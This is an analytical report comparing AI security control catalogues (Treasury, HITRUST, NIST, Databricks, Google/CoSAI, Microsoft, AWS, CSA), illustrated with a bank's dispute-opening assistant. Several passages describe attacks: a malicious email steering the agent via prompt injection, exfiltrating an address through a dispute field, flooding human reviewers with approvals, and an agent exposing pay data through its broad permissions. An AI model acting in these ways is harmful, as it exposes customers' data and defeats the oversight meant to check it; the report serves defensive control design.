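The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) in February 2026. It came from a government committee on financial infrastructure and an AI group within the industry's coordinating council. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit that develops security frameworks for financial firms, also worked on it.

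The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the framework as a practical resource for institutions of any size. The framework does not create a legal duty, but the Treasury says it will keep working with federal and state regulators, so a bank may still find it useful to show its examiners how its controls relate to the framework.

The framework adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI. That is a different document from the NIST Risk Management Framework that assessors use with SP 800-53. The FS AI RMF has 230 control objectives, which it arranges under the four functions of NIST's AI guide. For the bank's assistant, the functions would work roughly as follows:

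| Function | What it involves | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policies and responsibilities | Naming the person who can take the assistant offline |
| Map | Establishing what a system does and whom it can affect | Listing the records it can read and the actions it can take |
| Measure | Testing and tracking the risks | Finding how often a malicious email changes its behaviour |
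| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks | Requiring a member of staff to approve large disputes |

For a third-party model, a suitable control objective would be that the bank learns about a significant change before it affects customers. The bank could pin the model version or agree a contract that forbids changes without notice. Regular testing is a weaker control because it finds a change only after it has been made. Two banks could meet the same objective with different controls, and an assessor would need to judge whether each bank's choice was good enough.

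This makes the FS AI RMF easier to apply across institutions than a list of technical settings, but harder to audit consistently. The bank could use the framework to decide what it needs to achieve, then take specific tests from AISVS or FINOS's cloud catalogue.

Each institution answers a questionnaire about its use of AI, which places it in one of four adoption stages. The stage determines which of the 230 objectives the institution has to consider. Josh Magri, the chief executive of the Cyber Risk Institute, presents this as a way to make the framework usable by both community banks and multinationals.

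Assigning objectives by adoption stage saves effort for a bank that has barely started using AI. However, the stage describes the whole institution, while the danger often lies in a single system. A small bank's only AI application could be able to move customers' money. With AISVS, an organisation can address this by setting a level according to the system's risks. A bank at an early adoption stage should therefore look beyond its assigned objectives if it runs one powerful agent.

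The total of 230 objectives is also a poor measure of security coverage. The Treasury describes the framework as covering the operational, regulatory and consumer-protection sides of AI in finance, which means many objectives will concern matters that a security team does not handle. A fair comparison with a 44-item security list would start by excluding those objectives.

At the same time, the Treasury released the AI Lexicon, which defines AI concepts, capabilities and categories of risk for lawyers, engineers and supervisors. Shared definitions help with mapping because two documents can use the same term for different things. For example, the two agent specifications called ACS use the same initials for different names. The lexicon and the framework belong to a series that also covers identity, fraud, explainability and data practices.

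### HITRUST's AI security assessment

HITRUST is a US certifier that began in healthcare and now also works in other industries. It writes the requirements, approves the firms that assess organisations against them, and issues the certificates. Its general catalogue, the HITRUST CSF, has 14 categories, 49 control objectives and 156 control specifications. According to HITRUST (2026), the catalogue's structure comes from the ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 security standards, and its contents draw on more than 60 other laws, standards and frameworks.

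HITRUST launched its AI security assessment in November 2024. The assessment covers generative AI, models that only make predictions, and older systems that follow written rules. It has up to 44 requirements, depending on the system, grouped under 12 topics. The largest topic is the development of AI software, with eight requirements such as training staff, controlling changes to models and verifying where AI components came from. Another seven concern access, including rate limits and least privilege for generative models.

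HITRUST's 44 requirements address 13 threats. Some are specific to AI, such as prompt injection, and others are familiar threats that AI makes worse, such as attacks through suppliers. The threats also include data poisoning, model theft, and confabulation, which is HITRUST's name for confident but false output.

The figure of 44 comes from the specification for version 11.4.0 of the CSF. At the end of October, Catugal (2026) reported in *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates* that version 11.9 broadened the catalogue's coverage of AI. A company preparing for an assessment should therefore check the requirements for its own version and system before planning around 44.

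#### Who can get the certificate

Only an organisation that provides a deployed AI system can get the certificate, but it need not have trained the model. HITRUST gives the example of a company whose software summarises customer reviews using an OpenAI model. The company qualifies because it has built the model into its own product, although it would probably want to rely on OpenAI's evidence for controls over the training data.

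A job site whose staff paste CVs into someone else's chatbot does not qualify for certification, because it has a process that uses AI but no AI system of its own. Developers also cannot certify software that nobody has installed.

By this reasoning, the bank qualifies for its customer assistant. It could use HITRUST's inheritance scheme, in which a customer takes credit for a control that a certified supplier operates. This is HITRUST's version of the common controls in SP 800-53, so the bank would still need evidence for the parts it is responsible for.

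#### How it attaches to other certificates

HITRUST has three general assessments. The e1 is a short set of essential practices, the i1 is more comprehensive, and the r2 adapts to the organisation's risks. At first, an organisation could take the AI assessment only together with one of these. HITRUST's *Up to 44 added requirements* gives the example of an e1, which has 44 requirements of its own, so adding the AI set brought the total to as many as 88.

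The AI assessment became available separately in May 2026, according to HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*. By November, HITRUST was offering both routes, according to its *Addressing the AI Security Chasm*.

The separate route is quicker for a supplier whose customers want evidence about AI, but its certificate doesn't guarantee that an assessor also examined ordinary security practices, as the combined route did. Those practices still matter because, according to HITRUST's specification, AI systems are still IT systems and need conventional controls. A buyer who receives a standalone certificate should ask for separate evidence on matters such as staff accounts and software updates.

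The AI certificate lasts one year when it accompanies an e1 or i1 and two years when it accompanies an r2. A provider could replace a model several times in that period, so the buyer should also ask what the company tests after each change.

#### How the scoring works

An organisation that assesses itself gets only a readiness report. To be certified, it must have an approved outside firm examine documents, interview staff and test technical safeguards. HITRUST then checks the results and issues a certification report if the scores are high enough, or a validated report without a certificate if they are not.

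The AI assessment is called ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2. HITRUST set the minimum average score for the AI requirements at 83 for ai1 and 62 for ai2. An ai1 score reflects only whether the organisation has implemented a requirement, while an ai2 score also reflects the maturity of its policies, procedures and management, so the lower minimum does not mean that ai2 is easier.

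An average can hide individual failures. If all 44 requirements apply in an ai1 assessment, and a company scores 100 on 37 of them and zero on the other seven, its average is 84, which is above the threshold. One of the seven could be the requirement to filter the model's inputs. HITRUST has a process for corrective action plans, which can deal with such weaknesses.

For the ai2 route, HITRUST (2024) also requires an average of at least 62 in every domain, or subject area, of the underlying r2, with the AI requirements included. A low AI score therefore lowers both the AI average and its domain's average. This makes it harder to offset several weak controls in one domain with strong ones elsewhere, although strong scores in the same domain can still offset a single weak control.

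The detailed report is therefore more useful to a buyer than the certificate. A bank choosing a supplier could ask for the scores on the few requirements that matter most to its use. In October 2026, HITRUST introduced a service for sharing reports.

#### Two requirements read closely

HITRUST gives each requirement a Cross Version Identifier so that readers can find it in different editions of the CSF. Requirement 3040.0 covers AI security training. As HITRUST (2026) summarises it, data scientists, security staff and the teams that create and deploy AI software and models should receive this training at least once a year.

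This is easy to audit because the summary names the groups and sets a minimum frequency. AC-2 leaves the frequency of its account reviews blank. An assessor can compare a staff list with the training records, but the records would not show whether the training made anyone better at spotting a poisoned dataset.

Number 3039.0 concerns human intervention. People should be able to evaluate a model's output before relying on it, and to step in before the model acts. At the bank, an employee might see each proposed dispute and have a button to reject it. An assessor could test this by rejecting a dispute and checking that the payments system never receives it.

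The word "able" weakens the requirement. HITRUST's summary adds that people should intervene if they consider it necessary, which leaves the decision to them. If the assistant proposes 500 disputes a day and one employee approves them all within minutes, the safeguard exists but does little. The bank would need its own rule on which disputes require a proper review, and a way to check that reviewers sometimes reject proposals.

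HITRUST also links its requirements to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one of these attacks, the attacker tricks an agent into sending data out through the agent's own tools. For example, an attacker might use an email to get the assistant to copy an account holder's address into the free-text field of a dispute, where the other party to the payment could read it. HITRUST lists eight of MITRE's mitigations for this attack next to three of its own requirements, which include input filtering and human intervention. It does not show which mitigations match which requirements, so the reader cannot tell which requirement covers the MITRE mitigations on agent permissions, or how fully.

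#### What the assessment leaves out

The certificate covers only security. HITRUST says certified organisations will still have to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency. It offers a separate assessment of general AI risk management, which HITRUST's *How robust is your AI assurance?* presents as a way to find gaps in a company's programme.

HITRUST argues that the industry has plenty of AI standards but lacks reliable ways to measure whether companies follow them. It sells such measurements, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, neither FINOS's mitigations nor the FS AI RMF's objectives include a minimum score or provide customers with an outside party's assessment.

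In May 2026, version 11.8.0 of the HITRUST CSF added a mapping to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP replaced that edition less than three months later, so some of the numbers in the mapping no longer match OWASP's current list.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is preparing several overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI. They would suit organisations that already use the catalogue, including US federal agencies, because these organisations could extend their existing assessments instead of starting new ones.

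The project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), has been called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) since 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September directing federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier publications keep their old wording, so anyone searching for NIST's work on the subject now needs both sets of terms. The new name does not mean that the overlays cover only exceptionally capable systems.

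NIST proposes five use cases. One organisation may need several of them.

| Use case | Where it would apply in the bank example |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant | The customer assistant's answers from the bank's documents |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent |
| A single agent | The assistant's ability to open disputes |
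| Several agents working together | A future system in which the assistant passes cases to a second agent |
| Security controls for AI developers | The company that trained the language model |

The use cases are based on what an organisation does with AI, which helps when organisations share responsibility. The model's developer would look mainly at the fifth overlay, while the bank would combine the first and third. They would still have to agree on controls that are not clearly either party's responsibility, such as notice of a new model version.

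NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, a narrower aim than that of the two financial frameworks. The overlays will address particular components, such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. They will draw on NIST's guidance for secure AI development and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

SP 800-53 already has a control, CM-3, for managing changes to a system's configuration. An overlay could define a new version of a language model as such a change and specify which tests are required before approval. The organisation would then handle version pinning through its existing change process. This example is hypothetical because NIST has not published the generative AI overlay.

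NIST's overlay for predictive AI is the furthest along. NIST began the overlay project with a concept paper in August 2025, and on 8 January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for discussion at a workshop the following week. It asked for initial comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the first public draft. It also runs a Slack group where outsiders can comment between releases.

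In early December 2026 the project's page still listed only the concept paper and the outline for predictive AI, with no overlay for generative AI or agents. The bank could use the outline to think about its fraud model. For the customer assistant, it has to interpret SP 800-53 itself or borrow from another catalogue. It should not accept a supplier's claim to comply with NIST's generative AI overlay, because NIST has not published one.

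### Supervisors' expectations

Financial supervisors have mostly written about AI governance, but some of their expectations lead to security controls. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published a consultation report in June 2026 with 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) expect the report to influence how national supervisors work. They advise institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI systems and to strengthen their management of third-party risk.

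An inventory is also a security control. HITRUST requires one for deployed AI systems, and FINOS recommends recording the pinned version of each model and the application that uses it. With this record, a bank can immediately see which of its applications are affected when a researcher finds a flaw in a model.

FINOS warns in its entry on model availability (RI-07) that an application tied to one proprietary model may have no fallback when the provider has an outage. FINOS says this can violate business continuity expectations, and cites US examiners' guidance on the resilience of outside suppliers. A service agreement may compensate the bank for some downtime, but it does not keep the application running.

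The obvious control is a second model from another provider. The bank would have to test and pin that model too, because the first model's test results would not apply to it. The bank would also need to check that the limits on disputes still work after the switch, preferably by rehearsing the switch before an outage.

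## What do the AI platform vendors' control sets require?

The AI platform vendors' control sets mainly require customers to restrict access to data and models, filter what enters and leaves a model, limit what agents can do, and keep logs. The vendors also sell platforms for doing this, so some of their documents mix general security advice with instructions for particular products. An organization that uses a different platform has to separate the two.

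Databricks has the longest list, with 73 controls. Google's list has 24 and names no Google product. An industry coalition now maintains an expanded version of Google's list. Microsoft has a short AI chapter in a larger cloud security benchmark. Amazon Web Services (AWS) mainly offers ways to sort AI systems before choosing controls.

### The Databricks AI Security Framework

Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and use it to build AI systems. The second version of its AI Security Framework (DASF), released in February 2025, had 12 system components, 62 risks and 67 controls. Version 3.0 adds agents as a thirteenth component, with 35 new risks and 6 new controls, for a total of 97 risks and 73 controls. Databricks numbers its white paper on agents separately from the framework, as "Version 1.0".

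| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Data operations | Raw data; data preparation; datasets; the catalogue that governs them |
| Model operations | Algorithms; evaluation; models; model management |
| Deployment and serving | Requests to the model and the infrastructure that serves them; the model's responses |
| Operations and platform | Machine learning operations; platform security |
| Added in version 3.0 | Agentic AI |

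Fifteen of the new risks concern the agent itself, including its memory, its planning and its interactions with other agents. The other 20 concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Ten of these apply to the servers that offer tools, and ten to the client software that connects an agent to those servers. If the bank's assistant calls its dispute function directly, without MCP, many of those 20 will not apply.

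In one of Databricks' examples, an employee with no right to see pay data gets it through an agent, without an outside attacker or a malfunction. The employee asks how executive pay affects profit margins. Because the agent serves many kinds of user, it has access to a human resources tool. It fetches the pay figures and summarizes them for the employee, who has in effect used the agent's permissions.

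The six new controls are DASF 68 to 73. Three cover different kinds of MCP server, and the others cover registering agents, storing their state securely, and registering prompts. *Agentic AI Security* (Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues), Databricks' announcement of the new version, says the six include least privilege, sandboxing and human oversight. But the controls it cites for those subjects are numbered between 5 and 66, so they were already in version 2. An organisation that adopted version 2 may therefore have less to add than the announcement suggests, although it still has to apply the old controls to its agents.

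#### How the risks and controls connect

Databricks cross-references its risks and controls. Risk 13.10, for example, is Overwhelming Human in the Loop, in which an attacker sends so many requests for approval that the reviewers stop reading them properly. Databricks links it to five controls: monitoring alerts, a record of the model's inputs and outputs, automated evaluation, rate limits, and human feedback. A rate limit would help the bank most directly, because it would cap how many disputes reach the employee who approves them.

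The number of risks linked to a control is a poor guide to its importance, because the links do not show how much the control helps with each risk. Databricks links DASF 1, single sign-on with multi-factor authentication, to 18 of the 35 agent risks. One is Human Manipulation, in which an attacker uses an agent to mislead the people who trust it. A stronger login keeps unauthorized users off the platform, but it does nothing about a malicious email that the assistant is supposed to read.

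Databricks also publishes a spreadsheet, the compendium, for working with these links. A team can start from a component, find its risks and their controls, record which controls it has implemented, and look up related items in outside documents. These include MITRE's catalogues of attacks, OWASP's lists for language models and for machine learning, and material from NIST, ISO and HITRUST. A column called "DASF Revision" marks what version 3.0 added, although the introduction still gives the number of components as 12. Databricks warns in the spreadsheet that implementing a control does not guarantee compliance with any regulation.

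Each control also has a category, which indicates who has to act:

- **Out-of-the-box:** the platform does it by default, as with encrypting data in transit.
- **Configuration:** the customer changes a setting, such as requiring multi-factor authentication.
- **Implementation:** the customer has to design or build something, such as a way of monitoring a model's performance.

Of the first 40 controls, 9 are out-of-the-box, 7 are configuration and 24 are implementation. The customer therefore does most of the work, even where Databricks supplies the tool. These categories apply only to Databricks, so a bank on another platform would need to check which protections that platform turns on by default. They also do not show which of the bank's teams should act.

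Some out-of-the-box controls are promises about what Databricks itself will do. Under DASF 38, the company promises to address critical vulnerabilities within 14 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium-severity ones within 60. The bank cannot carry out this control, but it can ask for evidence that Databricks meets the deadlines.

#### One control read closely

The stated purpose of DASF 10, "Version data", is to let an organisation reverse data poisoning. Its description begins with an instruction to store the data in Delta tables, a storage format that Databricks created, but most of the description could be restated as requirements for any platform.

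| Advice that holds anywhere | Instruction for Databricks |
|---|---|
| Keep earlier versions of the data | Use Delta tables, which create a new version at every change |
| Limit who can read and change the data | Set access controls on the tables |
| Record where the data came from and who changed it | Use the lineage and audit records in Unity Catalog, Databricks' governance tool |
| Be able to return to an earlier version | Use the tables' "time travel" feature |

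The bank could do everything in the left column with another storage system that keeps versions. An auditor could test this by changing a fee in a test copy of the fee schedule, restoring the old version, and checking that the log records who made the change.

DASF 10 does not specify how long to keep old versions. If somebody alters the dispute rules in March and nobody notices until July, a 30-day history will no longer contain a clean copy. Restoring the document may also not be enough, because the altered passage will keep reaching the model until the software team rebuilds the assistant's search index.

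The bank also has to reconcile DASF 10 with DASF 12, which covers deleting records and their history to comply with privacy laws. DASF 10 depends on old copies that DASF 12 may require the bank to destroy. The bank needs a retention rule that satisfies both controls, which neither provides.

### Google's framework and the CoSAI Risk Map

Google's *Controls* lists the 24 controls of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in six groups: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. Most are a single sentence. For example, Input Validation and Sanitization reads "Block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models." This is a control objective, because it doesn't specify how to meet it or how to judge whether it has been met.

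Google states who can implement each control, using two roles. Model creators train or develop models, and model consumers use them in applications. The bank is a consumer, so it can set Agent Permissions but has to rely on its model provider for Training Data Sanitization. Google also links each control to specific risks, except for the assurance and governance controls, which apply to all risks.

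A companion page, Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, shows where each risk enters a system, where it becomes visible and where it can be reduced. Excessive Data Handling, for instance, can enter when an organisation fails to label its data properly, and then appear in both the model and the storage. At the bank, the assistant's memory might keep details from an account holder's email for years because nobody marked them for deletion.

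In September 2025, Google donated SAIF data, including the Risk Map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open (CoSAI, 2025). Google's version of the map still has 24 controls, while CoSAI's now has 35. Most of the 11 additions, such as limits on how long an agent may keep calling tools, concern agents and infrastructure, and one protects the indexes used in retrieval.

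CoSAI stores its map of components, risks, controls and roles as structured data files that other software can read. The Training Data Sanitization control has the same wording in both versions, but CoSAI's record contains more information.

| Field | Google | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Model creators | Model provider, data provider |
| Risks | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data | The same two, and poisoning of retrieval indexes |
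| Component | Not given | Data filtering and processing |
| Lifecycle stages | Not given | Data preparation, model training, evaluation |
| What it protects | Not given | Integrity, reliability, safety, privacy, fairness |
| Attackers it defends against | Not given | Those in the supply chain or with privileged access |
| Outside mapping | Not given | A mitigation in MITRE ATLAS |

CoSAI's more detailed roles suit shared responsibility better than Google's two. The bank's software team is an application developer, but the departments that write the fee schedules supply data. If the team looked up only the controls for application developers, it would miss Training Data Sanitization, so it should select every role the bank plays. There are seven roles in CoSAI's introduction but eight in its control data, including the end user.

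The lifecycle tags are less complete. Only 14 of the 35 controls have a lifecycle stage or an outside mapping. Agent Observability, which requires a log of what an agent does, has neither, so a bank that filtered the list for runtime controls would not find it. CoSAI (2025) explains that an empty field means the working group was uncertain or found no clear match, not that the control is irrelevant.

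CoSAI maps its items to MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (using the 2025 numbering, some of which has since changed) and STRIDE, Microsoft's classification of threats. It describes these mappings as a best effort that none of the other organisations has endorsed. Software checks that every link leads to an existing item, which catches mistyped identifiers, but people still have to judge whether the control reduces the risk.

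### Microsoft's cloud security benchmark

Microsoft's benchmark covers cloud security in 12 domains. Version 2 added the AI domain, which has seven controls. This version entered public preview in November 2025, and Microsoft still labelled it a preview in May 2026.

| Control | What it asks for | SP 800-53 controls Microsoft lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Deploy only models that have passed a formal approval | SA-3, SA-10, SA-15 |
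| AI-2 | Filter content at the input, during processing and at the output | SI-3, SI-4, AC-2 |
| AI-3 | Use standing instructions that steer the model and resist manipulation | SA-8, SI-16 |
| AI-4 | Give agent functions the least privilege they need | AC-6, AC-3, CM-7 |
| AI-5 | Have a person approve critical actions | IA-9, AC-2, AU-6 |
| AI-6 | Monitor for suspicious activity | SI-4, AU-6, IR-4 |
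| AI-7 | Keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses | CA-8, SI-2, RA-5 |

Microsoft expects an AI system to meet more than the domain's seven controls, because the domain also refers to controls elsewhere in the benchmark, such as those for application identities, encryption and logging.

Microsoft defines a security control as a "technology-agnostic" description of what to achieve, which would be a control objective in the sense used here. Under each control, a subcontrol gives practical steps, and an implementation example shows them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The principle of AI-1 is to approve models before using them. In its example, the customer sets a named setting in Azure Policy, a tool that enforces rules on cloud resources, to "Deny" so that Azure blocks any model not on the approved list. The customer then tries to deploy one approved model and one unapproved model. This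 test clearly shows whether the block works, but not whether the models were approved carefully.

AI-3 is much harder to verify. Microsoft suggests telling the model to ignore user input that contradicts its instructions, but this may not work. Microsoft also recommends labelling untrusted text, blocking known methods of stealing data, and testing with simulated attacks. It sets no pass mark for those tests, so the bank has to choose one.

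Microsoft rates all seven controls "Must have", so the ratings don't help a small team decide where to start. According to the benchmark's overview, each control identifies the people typically involved, but the AI entries have no such field. Microsoft describes how it divides work with its customers in separate shared responsibility models for AI and for agents.

#### The benchmark's mappings

Microsoft maps each AI control to SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001, the CIS Controls, the payment card industry's standard, and SOC 2, which auditors use to report on service companies. It recommends OWASP's Top 10 as a resource but does not map the controls to the list's numbered risks.

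The mappings list identifiers without stating how the items are related, and some of the relationships are weak. For example, Microsoft lists AC-2 (account management) beside AI-5 (human approval of critical actions). AC-2 can help the bank ensure that only current employees have reviewers' accounts. But the bank could comply with all twelve parts of AC-2 and still let the assistant open every dispute without approval, so evidence for AC-2 doesn't show that the bank meets AI-5.

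Microsoft's references to MITRE ATLAS are also inconsistent. AI-2 numbers prompt injection AML.T0011, but AI-3 and AI-7 use AML.T0051, as CoSAI does. Jailbreaking and data poisoning also have two numbers each, and in both cases the number under AI-2 is the outlier. Anyone who copies these references into a mapping should check them against ATLAS first.

### AWS's scoping matrices

AWS has two matrices that help an organisation describe its AI system before choosing safeguards. Their entries are types of system, so they are not control catalogues.

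AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, originally the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, sorts systems by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns.

| Scope | What the organisation does | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a public AI service | An employee asks a public chatbot for marketing ideas |
| 2 | Buys business software with AI built in | A scheduling program drafts meeting agendas |
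| 3 | Builds an application on another company's model | The customer assistant |
| 4 | Fine-tunes another company's model | A model adjusted using records of past disputes |
| 5 | Trains its own model | A language model built from scratch |

AWS then gives advice under five headings: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. In scopes 1 and 2, the organisation mostly reads contracts, assesses the provider and limits the data it submits. From scope 3 upwards, it also has to analyse threats to its own application, including prompt injection.

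AWS points out that a model has no access control over the information inside it, so an application has to check a user's permissions before it adds data to the model's input. In scopes 4 and 5, AWS recommends classifying the model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it. If the bank fine-tuned a model on confidential dispute records, only people cleared for those records should be able to query it. AWS also says the only fully effective way to remove somebody's data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new version.

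AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, released on 21 November 2025 (AWS News, 2025), sorts agents by how freely they can act.

| Scope | What the agent can do | Version of the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and recommend, but change nothing | It explains the dispute rules |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepare changes that a person must approve | It fills in a dispute for an employee to approve |
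| 3. Supervised agency | Act within limits once a person has started the task | It opens a dispute when an account holder asks |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks by itself | It watches payments and opens disputes unprompted |

The two matrices use the same scope numbers for different things, so "scope 3" is ambiguous without the name of the matrix. The bank's assistant is in scope 3 of both, but if an employee had to approve every dispute, the assistant would move to scope 2 of the agentic matrix and stay in scope 3 of the other.

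For each level of autonomy, AWS discusses identity, memory, logging, controls on the agent, limits on its authority, and coordination with other systems. The emphasis moves from approval in scope 2 to continuous monitoring and an off switch in scope 3. But autonomy is only part of the risk. AWS's examples are about scheduling meetings, and an agent that books a meeting without approval is in the same scope as one that moves money without approval. The bank should also consider how much harm an action could do and whether the bank could undo it. A person starts each task in scope 3, but that isn't very reassuring, since the person could be an attacker sending an email.

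AWS's prescriptive guidance is more detailed and sets out numbered practices for agents. Practice 2.1 is to analyse threats during design, 4.1 is to test prompts automatically, and 5.1 concerns the data used for fine-tuning. AWS marks all three "AI-specific", which helps teams with a conventional security programme find what is new. According to AWS, conventional measures can largely protect the parts of an agent that take in information and carry out actions, but the reasoning part needs additional measures because its decisions are probabilistic.

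### The sets side by side

| Set | Unit listed | Count | Who must act | Dependence on the vendor's products | Outside mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, DASF 3.0 | Risks and controls | 97 and 73 | The category separates the platform's work from the customer's | High in the descriptions, low in most titles | MITRE, OWASP, NIST, ISO, HITRUST |
| Google, SAIF | Controls | 24 | Model creators, model consumers or both | None named | None beside the controls |
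| CoSAI Risk Map | Controls, linked to risks and components | 35 controls | Eight roles | Low | MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI framework and OWASP, for 14 controls |
| Microsoft, benchmark version 2 (preview), AI domain | Controls | 7 | Set out in separate documents | Mostly neutral principles, Azure examples | SP 800-53 and five others |
| AWS, two scoping matrices | Types of system | 5 and 4 scopes | The first matrix shows how much the customer owns | Mixed | None for individual scopes |

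A set with more controls does not necessarily cover more, because some controls are broader than others. Microsoft's AI-2 covers filtering at three stages, which another catalogue might list as three controls. Databricks has separate controls for tracking training data, tracking training runs and managing the machine learning lifecycle.

### Do vendors list only what their products can do?

A buyer might object that a vendor's control set just lists the vendor's products. The vendor could describe safeguards in terms of its own tools, or leave out those it cannot or does not want to provide.

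Databricks' wording gives the objection some support. The descriptions of 37 of its first 40 controls name Databricks, one of its products, or a technology it created. The other three controls cover RAG, fine-tuning and labels for model versions. In the description of DASF 26, on fine-tuning, Databricks urges customers to use their data "to beat your competition" but identifies no risk that fine-tuning would reduce. AWS's advice on classifying models suggests that fine-tuning on sensitive data requires further controls.

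However, Databricks labels this column as a description of how to implement each control on its own platform, so product names are expected. Most of the control titles, such as "Encrypt data at rest", would suit any platform. The list also includes training users about AI risks, which no software feature can do alone, and under the entry on credentials, customers can store them in another company's tool.

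Google's list is the clearest counterexample, since none of its 24 controls names a Google product. As a result, it gives a software team very little idea of what to do next. Microsoft's set is partly tied to its own products. Five of its seven AI principles name no product, but AI-6 and AI-7 give Microsoft tools as examples, even though Microsoft defines the principles as "technology-agnostic". All seven implementation examples use Azure.

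Omissions are harder to assess because a missing control leaves no text to examine. One possible omission is notice of changes to a hosted model, which FINOS advises banks to obtain and which the model provider would have to give. Neither Google's list of 24 controls nor Microsoft's list of seven includes it, and both companies sell access to hosted models. That fits the objection but does not prove it, because both lists are short and a contract may cover notice instead. AWS does tell customers to consider what would happen if a provider's model became unavailable.

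The vendors' main answer is that outsiders help shape the sets. Veuve and colleagues credit reviewers from Atlassian, Experian and ComplyLeft, as well as work by MITRE, OWASP, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, and write that the Databricks framework "belongs to the community as much as it does to us". Outside reviewers can catch errors and gaps, but Databricks still publishes the framework and can change it without notice. Google's answer is stronger, because Google gave its data to a coalition that can add its own controls.

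Microsoft's control set separates principles from examples. *Microsoft Cloud Security Benchmark Guide MCSB with Control Domain Security Principle*, a third-party guide to the first version, reports that the benchmark usually recommends a cloud provider's own tool first, even when that provider is a competitor, but recommends Azure's tool where it is more mature and works across several clouds. It also reports that the benchmark never names products from other security vendors, so a bank that relied on it to choose a product would miss those options.

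Product instructions are also easier to act on. A bank on Azure can turn on the policy in AI-1 and test it the same day, whereas a product-neutral control about approved models would leave its engineers to find the setting themselves. A bank on another platform can replace the product names with plain descriptions and see whether a checkable safeguard remains. DASF 10 passes this test because keeping, protecting and restoring earlier versions of data makes sense on any system. DASF 27 fails because, without the product name, it advises the bank to train its own language model, and its description gives competitive reasons for doing so but no security reasons.

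## Which vendor-neutral catalogues connect the others?

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the main vendor-neutral catalogue for connecting the others. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a US non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security. The AICM covers ordinary computing as well as AI, so an organisation can map both general and AI-specific catalogues to it. AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, Germany's AIC4 and the European standard EN 304 223 are also vendor-neutral, but each has a narrower purpose.

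### Why a common reference saves work

An organisation that has to satisfy ten catalogues needs 45 mappings (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to connect every pair directly, but only ten if it maps each one to an eleventh catalogue that serves as a common reference. With 20 catalogues, it needs 190 mappings to connect every pair and 20 to use a common reference. With three, both methods need three mappings, so a common reference doesn't reduce the number.

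A common reference also reduces upkeep. When OWASP renumbered its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, an organisation with pairwise mappings would have had to revise nine of them, but only one if it used a common reference.

Mapping two catalogues to each other through a third mainly loses detail. Suppose one catalogue requires the bank to replace its assistant's credentials every 30 days, and another requires this only after a suspected theft. Both may map to the same broad control on managing credentials in the third catalogue. The two requirements would then appear to match, although the bank could meet either one and fail the other, so matches found this way need to be checked.

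Mapping through a common reference can also hide agreement on subjects the reference omits. If two catalogues limit how long an agent may keep calling tools but the common reference does not, the mappings will not show that the two agree. All ten mappings depend on the common reference, so all ten need checking when the reference has a new edition.

Mapping to a more detailed reference catalogue loses less information but takes longer. The Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue that includes AI, has 1,534 controls in 34 domains, about six times as many controls as the AICM. Its *AI Model & Agent Inventory & Lifecycle Management* (2026), which STIG Viewer reproduces, describes a control for tracking every AI model and agent from development to decommissioning, with its owner and purpose. Unlike Microsoft's lists of identifiers, the framework also records how mapped items are related.

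### The AI Controls Matrix

The AICM is a free spreadsheet. The Cloud Security Alliance released the first version in July 2025 with 243 control objectives, according to its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains.

The AICM builds on CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a catalogue for cloud computing. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the AICM as a superset of CCM 4.1, so a company that already follows the CCM can extend its existing work. Seventeen of the AICM's domains come from the CCM, one of them renamed, and Model Security is new. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists data centres, human resources, encryption and suppliers among the domains. The bank would therefore find its login and model controls in one catalogue, whereas AISVS leaves ordinary web security to another standard.

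Version 1.1 of the AICM maps to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, AIC4, AIUC-1, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile. The package includes no mappings to FINOS, HITRUST or OWASP's risk lists, so a bank that wanted to connect those through the AICM would have to make the mappings or find them elsewhere. Since August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026) has also provided the controls, questionnaire and mappings as structured data.

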